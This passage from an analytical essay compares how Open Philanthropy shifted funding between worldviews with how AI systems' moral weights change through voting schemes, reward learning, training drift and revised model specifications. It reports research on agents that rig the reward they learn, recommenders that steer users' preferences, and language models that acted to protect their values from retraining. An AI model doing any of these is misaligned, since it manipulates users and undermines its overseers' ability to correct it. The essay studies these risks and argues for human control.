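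A 30% share can be consistent with the 50% expected in 2018, because the 50% applied to all the money the organisation would ever spend, and it had expected to reach its peak level of giving perhaps ten or more years later. If it had spent a tenth of the total with a 30% long-term share, a long-term share of only about 52% for the rest would bring the overall figure to 50%.

The review concluded that extra money should go to catastrophic risks if Open Philanthropy could find good enough grants. It gave three reasons. Many health grants lay close to the funding bar, so the loss of assets affected them most. FTX's collapse had left work on catastrophic risks short of money. And rapid progress in AI had led Berger to expect it to have larger effects on the world, though some of his colleagues had already expected such progress. Berger had changed his mind about facts, and none of the three reasons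 was that future people matter more than the organisation had thought.

Open Philanthropy planned to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over a few years while keeping the higher bar. It estimated that the supply of grants above that bar had been growing by about 50% a year. If that growth stopped, Open Philanthropy would have to lower the bar or move the money elsewhere, and it hadn't decided which. An advance agreement between the portfolios could have settled this, but Open Philanthropy expected to revisit the division before the end of 2026.

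### Who bore the cuts

Open Philanthropy cut its funding for GiveWell's recommendations by 71%, from $350 million in 2022 to an average of $100 million a year from 2023 to 2025. The 2022 amount was equivalent to about half of everything Open Philanthropy recommended that year, while $100 million was about 13% of its total giving in 2023, which was above $750 million. In its 2018 smoothing policy, Open Philanthropy had suggested spreading large cuts over several years. If it had gone from $350 million to $100 million in four equal yearly steps, the charities would have received $675 million from 2023 to 2025 instead of $300 million.

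The cut was sudden, but GiveWell had been in discussions about it. GiveWell said the sum was towards the lower end of the range it had forecast in April 2023. Since 2021 it had expanded its search for programmes, hoping to raise $1 billion in 2025. It now dropped that projection and expected to find more good programmes than it could fund. GiveWell thought some of these could save a life for about $7,500. At that price, $100 million less for life-saving programmes means about 13,000 more deaths, not counting any good the money does elsewhere.

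Other donors didn't fill the gap. GiveWell's median forecast was that it would raise $421 million in 2024 from sources other than Open Philanthropy, but it raised $307 million. Berger felt partly responsible for the 2022 shortage because he thought news of the original $500 million plan had led some donors to hold back. A funder that announces large future budgets to help its grantees plan can leave them with less money if it later changes its mind.

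A funder's budget can change a lot for reasons unrelated to worldviews. GiveWell compares most of its grants on a single scale rather than dividing them between worldviews. *An update on GiveWell's funding projections* (2022) described how GiveWell went from a surplus to a shortage of funding in six months, because markets fell and the supply of good programmes grew. It therefore planned to raise its bar from 6 to 10 times the value of giving cash, and expected to stop investigating programmes clearly below that level.

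Open Philanthropy could cut GiveWell's budget more easily than most of its others. About 75% of what it expected to spend through its own health and wellbeing programmes in 2024 was already committed, so a 10% cut to that whole budget would have taken about 40% of the rest. It is also easier to stop and restart buying nets than to disband and rebuild a research team. Letting GiveWell's budget absorb shocks therefore makes sense if the aim is to limit disruption from switching. It protected Open Philanthropy's specialist programmes but shifted disruption onto an outside partner that had hired staff to find more programmes.

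The arrangement also weakens GiveWell's reasons to raise money. Berger listed GiveWell's success in raising money from other large donors as one reason for the 2023 cut, because those donors had already funded many of its best programmes. When GiveWell later raised less than expected, that became a minor reason to give it more. Setting the amount early in the year avoids the problem only until the next decision.

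### The price of waiting

The 2023 review delayed at least one promising programme. In March 2023, Open Philanthropy was about to advertise for someone to run its work on lead poisoning and other public health regulation. It waited because it didn't know what budget the review would leave, and the work on lead got its own budget six months later. Berger listed this among several delays that each seemed reasonable at the time but together were a mistake. He thought Open Philanthropy should have started sooner, even at the risk of cutting back later. Scheduled reviews can therefore delay new work while people wait for the result, a drawback that the comparison of holding rules left out.

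Open Philanthropy was also slow to act on what it was learning about AI. It committed about $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, but Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, judged that it should have expanded this work earlier. He blamed the delay on trouble hiring senior staff, disappointing results from earlier grants, and slowness in noticing that better AI systems had made the research more useful. Changing the budget faster would have solved only some of these problems, since money couldn't quickly produce the missing staff.

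A third case went more smoothly. Open Philanthropy had helped to buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue near Oxford, when FTX's promises made money seem plentiful. At the time, it told Effective Ventures, the charity that owned the building, that it would ask for a sale if the venue wasn't cost-effective enough, and the charity agreed. After FTX collapsed and the bar for funding rose, Open Philanthropy asked for the sale, and the charity was to keep the proceeds for its running costs and other projects. The purchase had other problems, including damage to the reputation of people who had nothing to do with it. But because the two sides had agreed on exit terms in advance, Open Philanthropy could change course without breaking a promise.

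### Areas the funders left

In March 2024, Berger wrote that Tuna and Moskovitz had become more involved and that their views would now affect some decisions that staff had recently made alone. Three months later, Good Ventures announced that it would leave several small areas and, by default, not enter new ones in the near term. The areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme. Good Ventures had funded $575 million of Open Philanthropy's recommendations in 2023, so at that level of giving the exits affected at most about $29 million a year.

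The affected grantees had already heard the news when Berger (2024) shared it in *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*. He apologised to them for the "negative surprise" and for not anticipating it better. A commenter on the post said the affected areas they knew of were wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, digital minds and gene editing. Grants for wild animals and farmed invertebrates had paid for much of the recent animal research at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Another funder agreed to support Rethink Priorities' insect work through 2026, but the organisation's other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding.

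The exits are best explained by what the funders wanted to support. Good Ventures said that its decision didn't reflect on the value of the grantees' work. If that's true, it hadn't lowered its opinion of the opportunities. It wasn't short of money, since it still planned to increase its total giving. The funders may also have had little credence that shrimp or digital minds matter morally, but they didn't give that as the reason.

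Proportional division would have protected even a worldview with 3% credence. Under the new arrangement, a small area could lose all its funding because the funders no longer wanted to support it. Open Philanthropy's staff could object, but they only had the power to recommend grants.

Open Philanthropy had exited an area more gently before, when it left criminal justice reform. In 2018 it planned to keep funding the area for at least several years. In late 2021 it turned the programme into an independent organisation so that the staff and their contacts could stay together after the area left the portfolio.

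### Back to about 10%

Open Philanthropy directed $87 million to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2024 and promised $175 million for 2026. According to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), this would be a little over 10% of its giving for the year, so the total would be somewhat below $1.75 billion. The share was close to the one expected for straightforward charity in 2018, although mostly for other reasons.

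One reason was that Good Ventures' assets had risen by about 50% since the end of 2023, and it wanted to give faster. But changes in assets can't explain all the revisions. In early 2024, Open Philanthropy's assets were about 25% below their level at the end of 2021, so a 50% rise would take them to roughly 12% above that level. GiveWell's recommendations were nonetheless due to receive far less than the $300 million of 2021 or the $500 million then planned for later years. The difference reflects the move towards catastrophic risks, new programmes that Open Philanthropy had found for itself, and GiveWell's success with other donors.

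A more important reason was a new way of comparing the two organisations' estimates. Each had tried valuing a sample of the other's grants. On Coefficient Giving's grants, its own estimates were 1.27 times GiveWell's in 2022 and about 3 times GiveWell's in 2025. Both sets of researchers largely agreed about GiveWell's grants. Coefficient Giving gave their views equal weight and raised its adjustment in GiveWell's favour from 1.18 to 1.6. It also raised its estimate of how much of GiveWell's benefit comes through health, from 50% to 77%, and it values health 25% more highly than GiveWell does. The combined change is

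(1.6 / 1.18) × (1.1925 / 1.125) ≈ 1.44,

so GiveWell's recommendations looked 44% better than before. The nets and vaccines were much the same, but Coefficient Giving had become less sure of its own figures. This is a change of empirical belief, and it shows how much can depend on the rate used to convert one team's estimates into another's. If GiveWell's researchers had been a little more optimistic about policy grants, its charities might have received tens of millions of dollars less.

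Coefficient Giving also chose to be slightly more generous than its calculations suggested, because it suspected that it favoured its own staff's work. This gives modest protection against the biases that arise when people who run one bucket help set the size of another.

Its leaders disagreed about whether worldview diversification was a further reason. Berger thought that supporting safer, better-evidenced charities had some additional value as diversification. Otis Reid, who was running the health and wellbeing portfolio, thought the cost-effectiveness estimates already captured the benefits. If Reid is right, GiveWell's share should rise and fall with those estimates, whereas on Berger's view it should keep some of its money even when the estimates no longer favor it. They could agree on $175 million because the estimates and the case for diversification both supported it that year.

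### What hidden credences leave open

Outsiders cannot tell from Open Philanthropy's budgets alone whether its credence in the long-term worldview changed. If that credence was 0.5 throughout, the worldview's 30% share up to 2022 would reflect a shortage of good grants, as Berger said, and later growth would mean that the shortage was easing. If the credence was 0.3 until 2022 and then rose to 0.5, the same budgets would look like the result of a following rule.

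It is unclear whether the staff's or the funders' credences matter. Karnofsky, whose change of mind did much to shape the 2018 plan, later left to work on AI safety. By 2024 about 15% of the money came from donors other than Good Ventures, many of them committed to particular causes, and Berger warned that the mix of grants less and less reflected what his organisation's leaders would choose freely.

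Public explanations may also be incomplete. A funder can blame the stock market without offending anybody, but telling a grantee that its cause now seems less important is awkward. So the lack of stated moral reasons after 2018 doesn't prove that the funder's moral credences didn't change. Even if we knew those credences, one foundation's history couldn't show which rule works best, because nobody knows what its grants would have achieved under a different rule. But that history is good evidence that shares of funding can change a lot for reasons that a theory of changing moral credences doesn't cover.

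### Changing the worldviews themselves

A foundation can also change its shares by redrawing the worldviews. Open Philanthropy's 2018 scheme began with two questions, whether animals count and whether to focus on the distant future, which give four combinations of answers. Open Philanthropy treated the two long-term combinations as almost the same because they led to similar grants, which left three worldviews. Equal credence in all four combinations gives the long-term worldview 50% of the money, while an equal split among the three worldviews gives it 33%.

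Careful accounting avoids that mistake, because merging two worldviews should mean adding their credences. Redrawing the lines between worldviews is harder. One supporter of worldview diversification thinks the human-centred, near-term worldview lacks a good philosophical basis, since it is hard to justify ignoring both animals and future people. This supporter would instead devote the three buckets to reducing suffering, reliably increasing what humanity can do, and long shots with enormous potential benefits. Global health would belong in the second bucket, because healthy people help build a better future. The main disagreements would be about how far to trust speculative estimates, and how the full value of improving human lives compares with that of relieving suffering.

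Suppose the director has 0.5 credence in the long-term worldview, 0.3 in the human-centred one and 0.2 in the animal-inclusive one. She splits the 0.5 between a version that trusts speculative estimates (0.3) and one that would rather help the future by making people healthier and richer now (0.2). Under the old scheme, if the long-term bucket goes to catastrophic risks, they get 50% of the money and nets get 30%. Under the new one, the second bucket gets 0.3 + 0.2 = 50% and catastrophic risks get 30%, even though none of her beliefs has changed.

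The proposal's author expected it to leave existing practice mostly intact, but critics doubted this. They argued that money for increasing human capacity might go to education rather than saving infants, or to people in richer countries rather than the very poor, who may have less chance to contribute. Others objected that many donors think saving a life is valuable in itself. The author replied that lives are so much cheaper to save in poor countries that the bucket would probably still focus there. If the critics are right, the larger bucket may end up paying for fewer nets, because its money now has a different purpose.

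In 2023, Open Philanthropy renamed its "Longtermism" portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks", partly because it didn't see the dangers from AI and biology as only long-term issues. Someone who cares only about people alive today could support much of that spending, so the portfolio's share of funding no longer measures support for the long-term worldview, if it ever did. The other portfolio combines work on farm animals and human health.

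Before a foundation adopts new buckets, it could work out the shares that its current credences imply under the old and new definitions. If the shares differ, adopting the new buckets is a form of rebalancing, and the foundation should apply the same notice periods and limits on sudden cuts as it would after a change in its credences.

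## AI systems whose values keep changing

An AI system that acts on several moral theories may have no money to divide between them. Each theory's share is instead its weight, meaning how much its ranking of the options counts when the system chooses. In some experimental systems, a programmer writes these weights as numbers, which can be edited in seconds. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, contain no such numbers, and researchers can only infer from a model's answers how much it favours one moral consideration over another. To change a language model's priorities, a developer has to train or instruct it differently and then test the result.

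### Credences as votes

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, gave such a program a reward function and a credence for each moral theory. They wanted a theory's influence to depend only on its credence, so they did not simply weight the rewards by credence and add them up. Under that method, a theory would gain influence if its rewards were measured in smaller units.

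The first method, Nash voting, gives every theory the same budget of votes for each episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. At every step, each theory votes for or against the available actions. The program multiplies each theory's votes by its credence, takes the action with the highest total, and subtracts the votes each theory used from its budget. The theories learn how to vote by competing over many episodes.

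Ecoffet and Lehman tested this on trolley problems in a small grid. A trolley is about to hit X people, and the agent can divert it so that it hits one person. A utilitarian theory counts all harm equally, while a deontological theory, which judges acts by rules, counts only harm that the agent causes. When an episode had one such decision, the theory with the higher credence always determined it, however large X was. Saving votes had no benefit, so both theories used them all. A fall in credence from 0.51 to 0.49 would therefore reverse the decision, as it does for a maximiser in Lloyd's Distribution. When an episode had two decisions and the second X was unpredictable, the agent saved votes if few people were at risk in the first.

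Nash voting was also bad at compromise. In another test, the agent could do nothing, divert the trolley towards two people, or stop it by pushing a large man onto the tracks. Both theories rank diverting second when X is above 2, but the agent almost never did it, because the theory with more credence could outvote the other. It sometimes diverted the trolley after Ecoffet and Lehman trained each theory without information about which opponent it faced.

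Variance voting, the other method, rules out tactical votes. It divides the actual strength of each theory's preferences by how much that theory's valuations typically vary between options. Suppose the trolley threatens three people in half of all episodes and nine in the other half, and each harm that a theory counts is worth −1. Utilitarianism prefers diverting by 2 or by 8, while the deontological theory always prefers doing nothing by 1. Dividing by the standard deviations, 2.92 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for the deontological theory, gives a preference of 0.69 or 2.74 for diverting and 2 against. The agent diverts the trolley from three people if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.74, and from nine if it is above 0.42.

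The thresholds change if the agent can also press a button that harms 300 people, which neither theory would favor pressing. On Ecoffet and Lehman's values, pressing it has a value of −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under the deontological theory. The button therefore increases the variation in utilitarian values far more than in deontological ones, and the other utilitarian preferences shrink after scaling. The agent now needs a credence in utilitarianism above 0.94 to save the three people and above 0.80 to save the nine. These thresholds come from applying their formula to a simplified case. In their own experiment, the button made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. A theory's effective weight can thus fall sharply while its credence stays the same, much as Open Philanthropy's shares moved with its money and opportunities.

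In most of their paper, Ecoffet and Lehman assume fixed credences set by the designer, perhaps from a survey. But they also trained the voting in simulation under a wide range of credences, so that a designer could later enter new ones without retraining the agent. They left open how an agent might revise its own credences from experience.

A following rule is very easy to apply in an agent built this way. Nash voting also implies a rule for savings, though Ecoffet and Lehman don't discuss one. Suppose credence in utilitarianism falls from 0.5 to 0.2 mid-episode, before that theory has used its votes. Each saved vote then has two fifths of its former force, while the other theory's votes gain force. This is the rule that multiplies savings by the ratio of new credence to old, and it would give a theory that could foresee its loss of credence a reason to vote early.

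Some systems that represent moral theories explicitly don't use fixed credences as weights. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planner that ranks the theories, so that a lower-ranked theory matters only when those above it rate the options equally. In its example, a utilitarian theory favours stealing insulin and an absolutist one favours waiting. A change of mind has no effect until it reverses the ranking, and then it has its full effect at once. *Accounting for Context* (2026) instead lets credences vary with the situation. Because they must add up to 1, lowering the credence in one theory for a contextual reason may raise another's without any new evidence for it.

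### Steering what it will learn to value

A system that learns its values while acting on them may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change the reward function it ends up with on average. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but can't alter.

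Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever goal the parent names. The child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Success is worth 10 points for a banker but only 1 for a doctor, because banking is easier. A child who wants as much reward as possible asks the mother, and so chooses the goal while appearing to learn it. Now suppose that asking the mother takes 1 point off either goal. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from asking the father. To get the easier goal, the child accepts a loss by both standards, ending up with 9 points instead of 10 by the banker's and 0 instead of 1 by the doctor's.

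If the parents always agree, and the child doesn't know on what, asking either of them only reveals a fact, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the parents' answers are independent and each is equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor", the child has an even chance of each career whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. Bayes' rule places the same condition on studies, which can't raise the credence one expects to have afterward.

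However, an unriggable process may still allow manipulation. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss determines whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half either way. But the agent will reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. A director who checked only whether a bucket's studies raised her credence on average would miss this kind of manipulation.

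Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a grid where each step reduced the reward by 0.1 and the agent could visit either parent, collect money or pick up a stethoscope. They compared an ordinary agent with a "counterfactual" one, whose goal was whatever it would have learned by going straight to the mother. They treated the mother's answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
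|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money: expects 4.9, gets −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer: expects 5.2, gets 2.45 on average | Asks the mother: 5.0 on average |

In the second case, the ordinary agent gains by not learning. As long as it asks nobody, it counts half of the banker's reward, although it could predict what either parent would say.

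The counterfactual method is like telling an agent to maximise whatever somebody would have written in an envelope if the agent had never been switched on. Writing a new message doesn't help the agent, because it can't change what the person would have written. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process is almost certainly riggable if humans can modify it while it runs. Making it uninfluenceable requires settling a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". A developer might want both the power to correct an agent's values later and an assurance that the agent can't steer the correction, but these aims conflict.

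These examples prove that such behaviour can be optimal, but they don't show how common it is in large systems. Greenblatt and colleagues reported in 2024 that some language models acted in experiments to protect their existing values from further training. Later tests found this behaviour in some models but not others.

### Whose values, and when

The people who give an agent feedback may change too. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study systems whose users come to want different things, partly because of what the systems do. They compare eight ways of scoring a system's behaviour. These concern the user's values, not the system's own, but several closely resemble the rules for shares, though the paper doesn't draw that parallel.

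Scoring each moment by what the person wants at that moment resembles a following rule. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would if he became a believer. The first one he sees scores −100, and each later one scores 100. Over ten steps, making Bob a believer and keeping him one scores −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so a system that maximises this score will do it. The total is positive for any run longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained on clicks come close to this objective.

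Scoring everything by the person's original wishes resembles a holding rule. It protects Bob if he starts out sceptical. But if he starts out as a believer, the system will keep him one, and if he loses his faith by chance, it will persuade him to believe again. Retraining the system at intervals may not help, because Bob will keep asking for more of the same. A fixed standard can also change people. Derek badly wants to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into that life and keep him there, even though each step scores −10 by his new standards.

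Carroll and colleagues' own proposed objective resembles an advance agreement. Their system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one that can't be improved by one set of values without becoming worse by another. No former or future self has grounds to object, but in Bob's case the system may do nothing at all. Carroll and colleagues found that none of the eight objectives both prevented objectionable influence and left the system reliably useful.

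Shorter planning horizons don't solve the problem either. A system that looks only one step ahead can't plan a long campaign to convert Bob, but it will serve clickbait because it ignores the later loss of trust. For a long-running agent, the campaign is the greater danger, because if users' approval sets its future weights, the agent has time to make users easier to please.

### Weights that nobody wrote down

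A language model's moral judgments vary a good deal even when the model itself has not changed, so researchers need to know how much they vary before asking whether its moral priorities have changed. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) collected 129,156 judgments of everyday conflicts from four models. In a smaller test that compared three ways of asking for a verdict, the structured ones produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time, and all three did so in only 35.7% of cases. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant emotional pictures or stories could shift judgments by over 30%, even in clear cases.

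Other sources of variation are smaller. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five models' answers with and without reasoning beforehand, using the majority of three answers each time. Claude and Gemini reversed their verdicts in 1% of scenarios, GPT-5.5 in 6% and Qwen3.5 in 9%. In every model, the ethical framework it cited changed more often than its verdict. The framework a model cites is therefore a poor measure of how much weight the model gives it.

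Priorities can also shift during a conversation. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) presented dilemmas that grew more complex step by step and ranked models by how strongly they favoured each moral value. On one value, Qwen-plus dropped from second place to sixth between steps, while Claude and GLM-4-Air barely moved on any. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that models adopted much less of an opposing moral view once it was more than a certain distance from their own, and that this distance differed between models. This is nearly the reverse of a band rule, which ignores small differences and responds to large ones. An agent that behaved this way might be hard to move far at once but easier to move in small steps.

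With this much noise, comparisons between model versions need care. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas about breaking a rule. In the basic dilemmas, 19 leaned towards keeping the rule, and newer models from Meta, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tended to lean further that way than older ones. Models tested in 2023 had been closer to undecided. But adding details about consequences, emotions or relationships moved most of the 22 towards breaking the rule, so the trend may not hold in realistic settings.

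*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that more capable models from the major providers differed more from a human baseline, though its author calls the results preliminary because the sample was small. But *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found that GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models chose care and fairness most often and rarely chose sanctity or loyalty. The broad order of priorities may be fairly stable even if the strength of each keeps changing. These comparisons cannot isolate the cause, since successive models differ in size, data and training methods.

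### What further training changes

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) come closer to identifying the cause by testing the same models repeatedly during training. They adapted 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for an earlier dataset, and collected five answers to each question. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed, and its labels matched the researchers' in 92 of 100 sampled answers.

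The first experiments used fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15. The examples explain much of the difference, since 72.3% of the relevant ones in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers mainly use both sets to teach models to follow instructions, so a model's answers on immigration can shift without anyone intending it.

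The next stage, preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers, one marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift from one standard dataset as minimal. That description fits the results on abortion better than those on climate change. Support rose by 5 to 11 points on abortion, depending on the algorithm, and by up to 27 on climate change. They think the drift was limited because the paired answers usually differed in style and hardly at all in values.

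One experiment used 9,453 prompts, each paired with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supportive answers were marked as better, training with an algorithm called DPO raised the model's support on immigration by 53 points, while training with another, PPO, left it unchanged. PPO includes a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage of training, and weakening the penalty allowed more drift. The penalty is in effect a holding rule inside the training process, and the developer sets its strength.

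The experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and measured opinions on topics, not the weight given to moral theories. However, Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Josh Engels and others that found a similar pattern in the safety properties of Google's Gemini. If large models behave the same way, a developer who retrains an agent to make it better at spreadsheets could accidentally shift its moral priorities.

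### Rewriting the rules

Developers also change models' values on purpose, by revising the documents that describe how the models should behave. Anthropic published the first version of its constitution for Claude in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), one reason was that Claude had struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why Anthropic wants certain behaviour to exercise good judgment. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the new version relies more on principles and less on rigid rules, but keeps some absolute bans. It also reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to generate training data and rank responses.

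Anthropic released a model trained on the new values before it published the document describing them. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts that in late 2025 Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its values, which Anthropic confirmed was part of the model's training. The published constitution applies to Anthropic's mainline models, and Anthropic notes in it that some specialised models don't fully fit it (*Claude's Constitution*, 2026).

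OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's equivalent, the Model Spec, a "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI revises the document in smaller steps. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the changes of 18 August 2026, which clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and removed guidance meant for older models. OpenAI has said it will publish new versions in a public repository but won't write a blog post about each one. Anyone can compare versions there, but people who depend on a model have to check for changes themselves.

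The companies mostly give practical reasons for these revisions and, like Open Philanthropy after 2018, seldom say that they now find a moral view more or less credible. A new document also doesn't settle how much weight a model gives each value, because the document's principles can conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) links differences in models' behaviour to problems in their specifications. It also describes earlier work that took input from 1,002 participants and found that different groups prioritised conflicting values. Asking the public would therefore give a developer several sets of weights to choose from.

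### Retrained halfway through a task

Suppose a town uses an AI agent to schedule 1,000 home repairs over ten months. The agent gives equal weight to two views, one that the worst-housed tenants should come first and the other that each repair should help as many people as possible. Large blocks are cheap to repair in the first five months, while scaffolding is up, so the agent spends 500 repairs on them and reserves the other 500 for the worst-housed. The town writes to 200 of the worst-housed tenants with their repair dates. The developer then retrains the agent, which now gives a weight of 0.2 to the first view and 0.8 to the second. None of the works above examines such a case, so the answers here are inferences.

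| Rule for the last 500 repairs | Chosen for the worst-housed | Chosen to help the most people |
|---|---|---|
| Divide them by the new weights | 100 | 400 |
| Finish the old plan | 500 | 0 |
| Keep the dated appointments, then divide the rest by the new weights | 260 | 240 |

Dividing the repairs according to the new weights breaks at least 100 appointments. It also ignores the earlier bargain, under which the people in the worst housing waited their turn. Lloyd's procedure would probably reserve more than 100 repairs for them, because it uses a new hypothetical bargain based on the new weights. But under that procedure, the tenants' appointments would be no more binding than any other part of the plan, unless breaking promises is wrong according to the theories themselves.

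How far the developer should defer to the new weights depends on why they changed. If the developer found a serious moral mistake in the old ones, the dead-hand argument applies, and finishing the old plan would mean acting on a view that the developer has rejected. If the weights moved because the new training data happened to favour large blocks, nobody has changed their mind, and following the new weights would redirect 400 repairs by accident. The case for following new credences assumes that they are usually better informed than the old ones, but credences that drifted unintentionally may not be. Before applying new weights to unfinished work, the developer should be able to point to a decision to change them.

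The town should have some say over that decision, since it set the task and answers to the tenants. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* describes OpenAI's revised document as a five-level chain of command that ranks the sources of a model's instructions. In a similar arrangement, the developer could set limits and let the town choose the weights within them. The agent shouldn't be able to choose. If it could send its records to either the housing office or the finance office for review, and the latter set easier targets, it would be in the position of the child with two parents. It also shouldn't control the date of retraining, because it could sign contracts beforehand that its successor couldn't undo.

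If the town and its tenants jointly controlled the agent, they could agree to let each side's influence vary with the accuracy of its forecasts, as in Critch and Russell's theorem. That agreement would not support a shift in influence that came from the training data.

The tenants with appointments have the strongest claim. The town made them a promise, and some may have arranged time off work or turned down another contractor. The town owes them the repair whatever the agent now recommends, and it can book those 200 jobs by hand if necessary. The other worst-housed tenants have a weaker claim because the town promised them nothing. But they waited while the large blocks went first, which is a reason for the town to consider giving them more than 60 of the remaining 300 repairs.

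The developer mainly owes the town warning and time. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) links to a list of models that the company plans to withdraw, and *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a tracker run by another company, records that OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026. The town can use a withdrawal date to plan when to switch, but to learn what the switch will change, it needs to run both versions on its own list of repairs and see which homes move up or down.

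### Many copies at once

A foundation that changes its credences moves only its own money, but when a developer updates a model, every copy can change on the same day. Suppose 100 foundations each misjudge a credence by about 5 points, independently of each other. Their average is off by only about half a point, because their errors partly cancel. If 100 towns use copies of one agent whose credence is off by 5 points, their average is off by the full 5. This is a reason to demand stronger evidence before updating the model than a single director would need before changing a foundation's credences.

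The developer can also make the change gradually by updating some copies before others, so that no copy is left between two sets of values. It could update a tenth of the copies each week and stop if the results looked bad. In the meantime, two towns with identical housing would get different decisions, which some tenants could fairly resent. The developer could instead start new tasks on the new version and let the old version finish the tasks it had begun. A foundation can't do this, because it can't keep last year's director on to finish earlier grants.

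Users also bear most of the cost of switching, because the agent has no staff to dismiss or contacts to rebuild. They have to test the new version, rewrite instructions and explain changed decisions. In the earlier calculation of the best band, the time between reallocations grew with the square root of the cost of each one, so a developer that bears only a twentieth of the cost and ignores the rest will update about four and a half times as often as it should (√20 ≈ 4.5). Charging the developer for users' costs would correct this in theory, but a minimum notice period or a guaranteed overlap between versions is easier to enforce.

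An overlap should have an exception for dangerous faults. If the old weights would lead the agent to approve repairs that injure people, stability would not justify letting it finish its task. The developer should be able to halt every copy at once, even though the town would then have to keep its appointments by other means. But an emergency that justifies halting the agent doesn't by itself show what its new weights should be.
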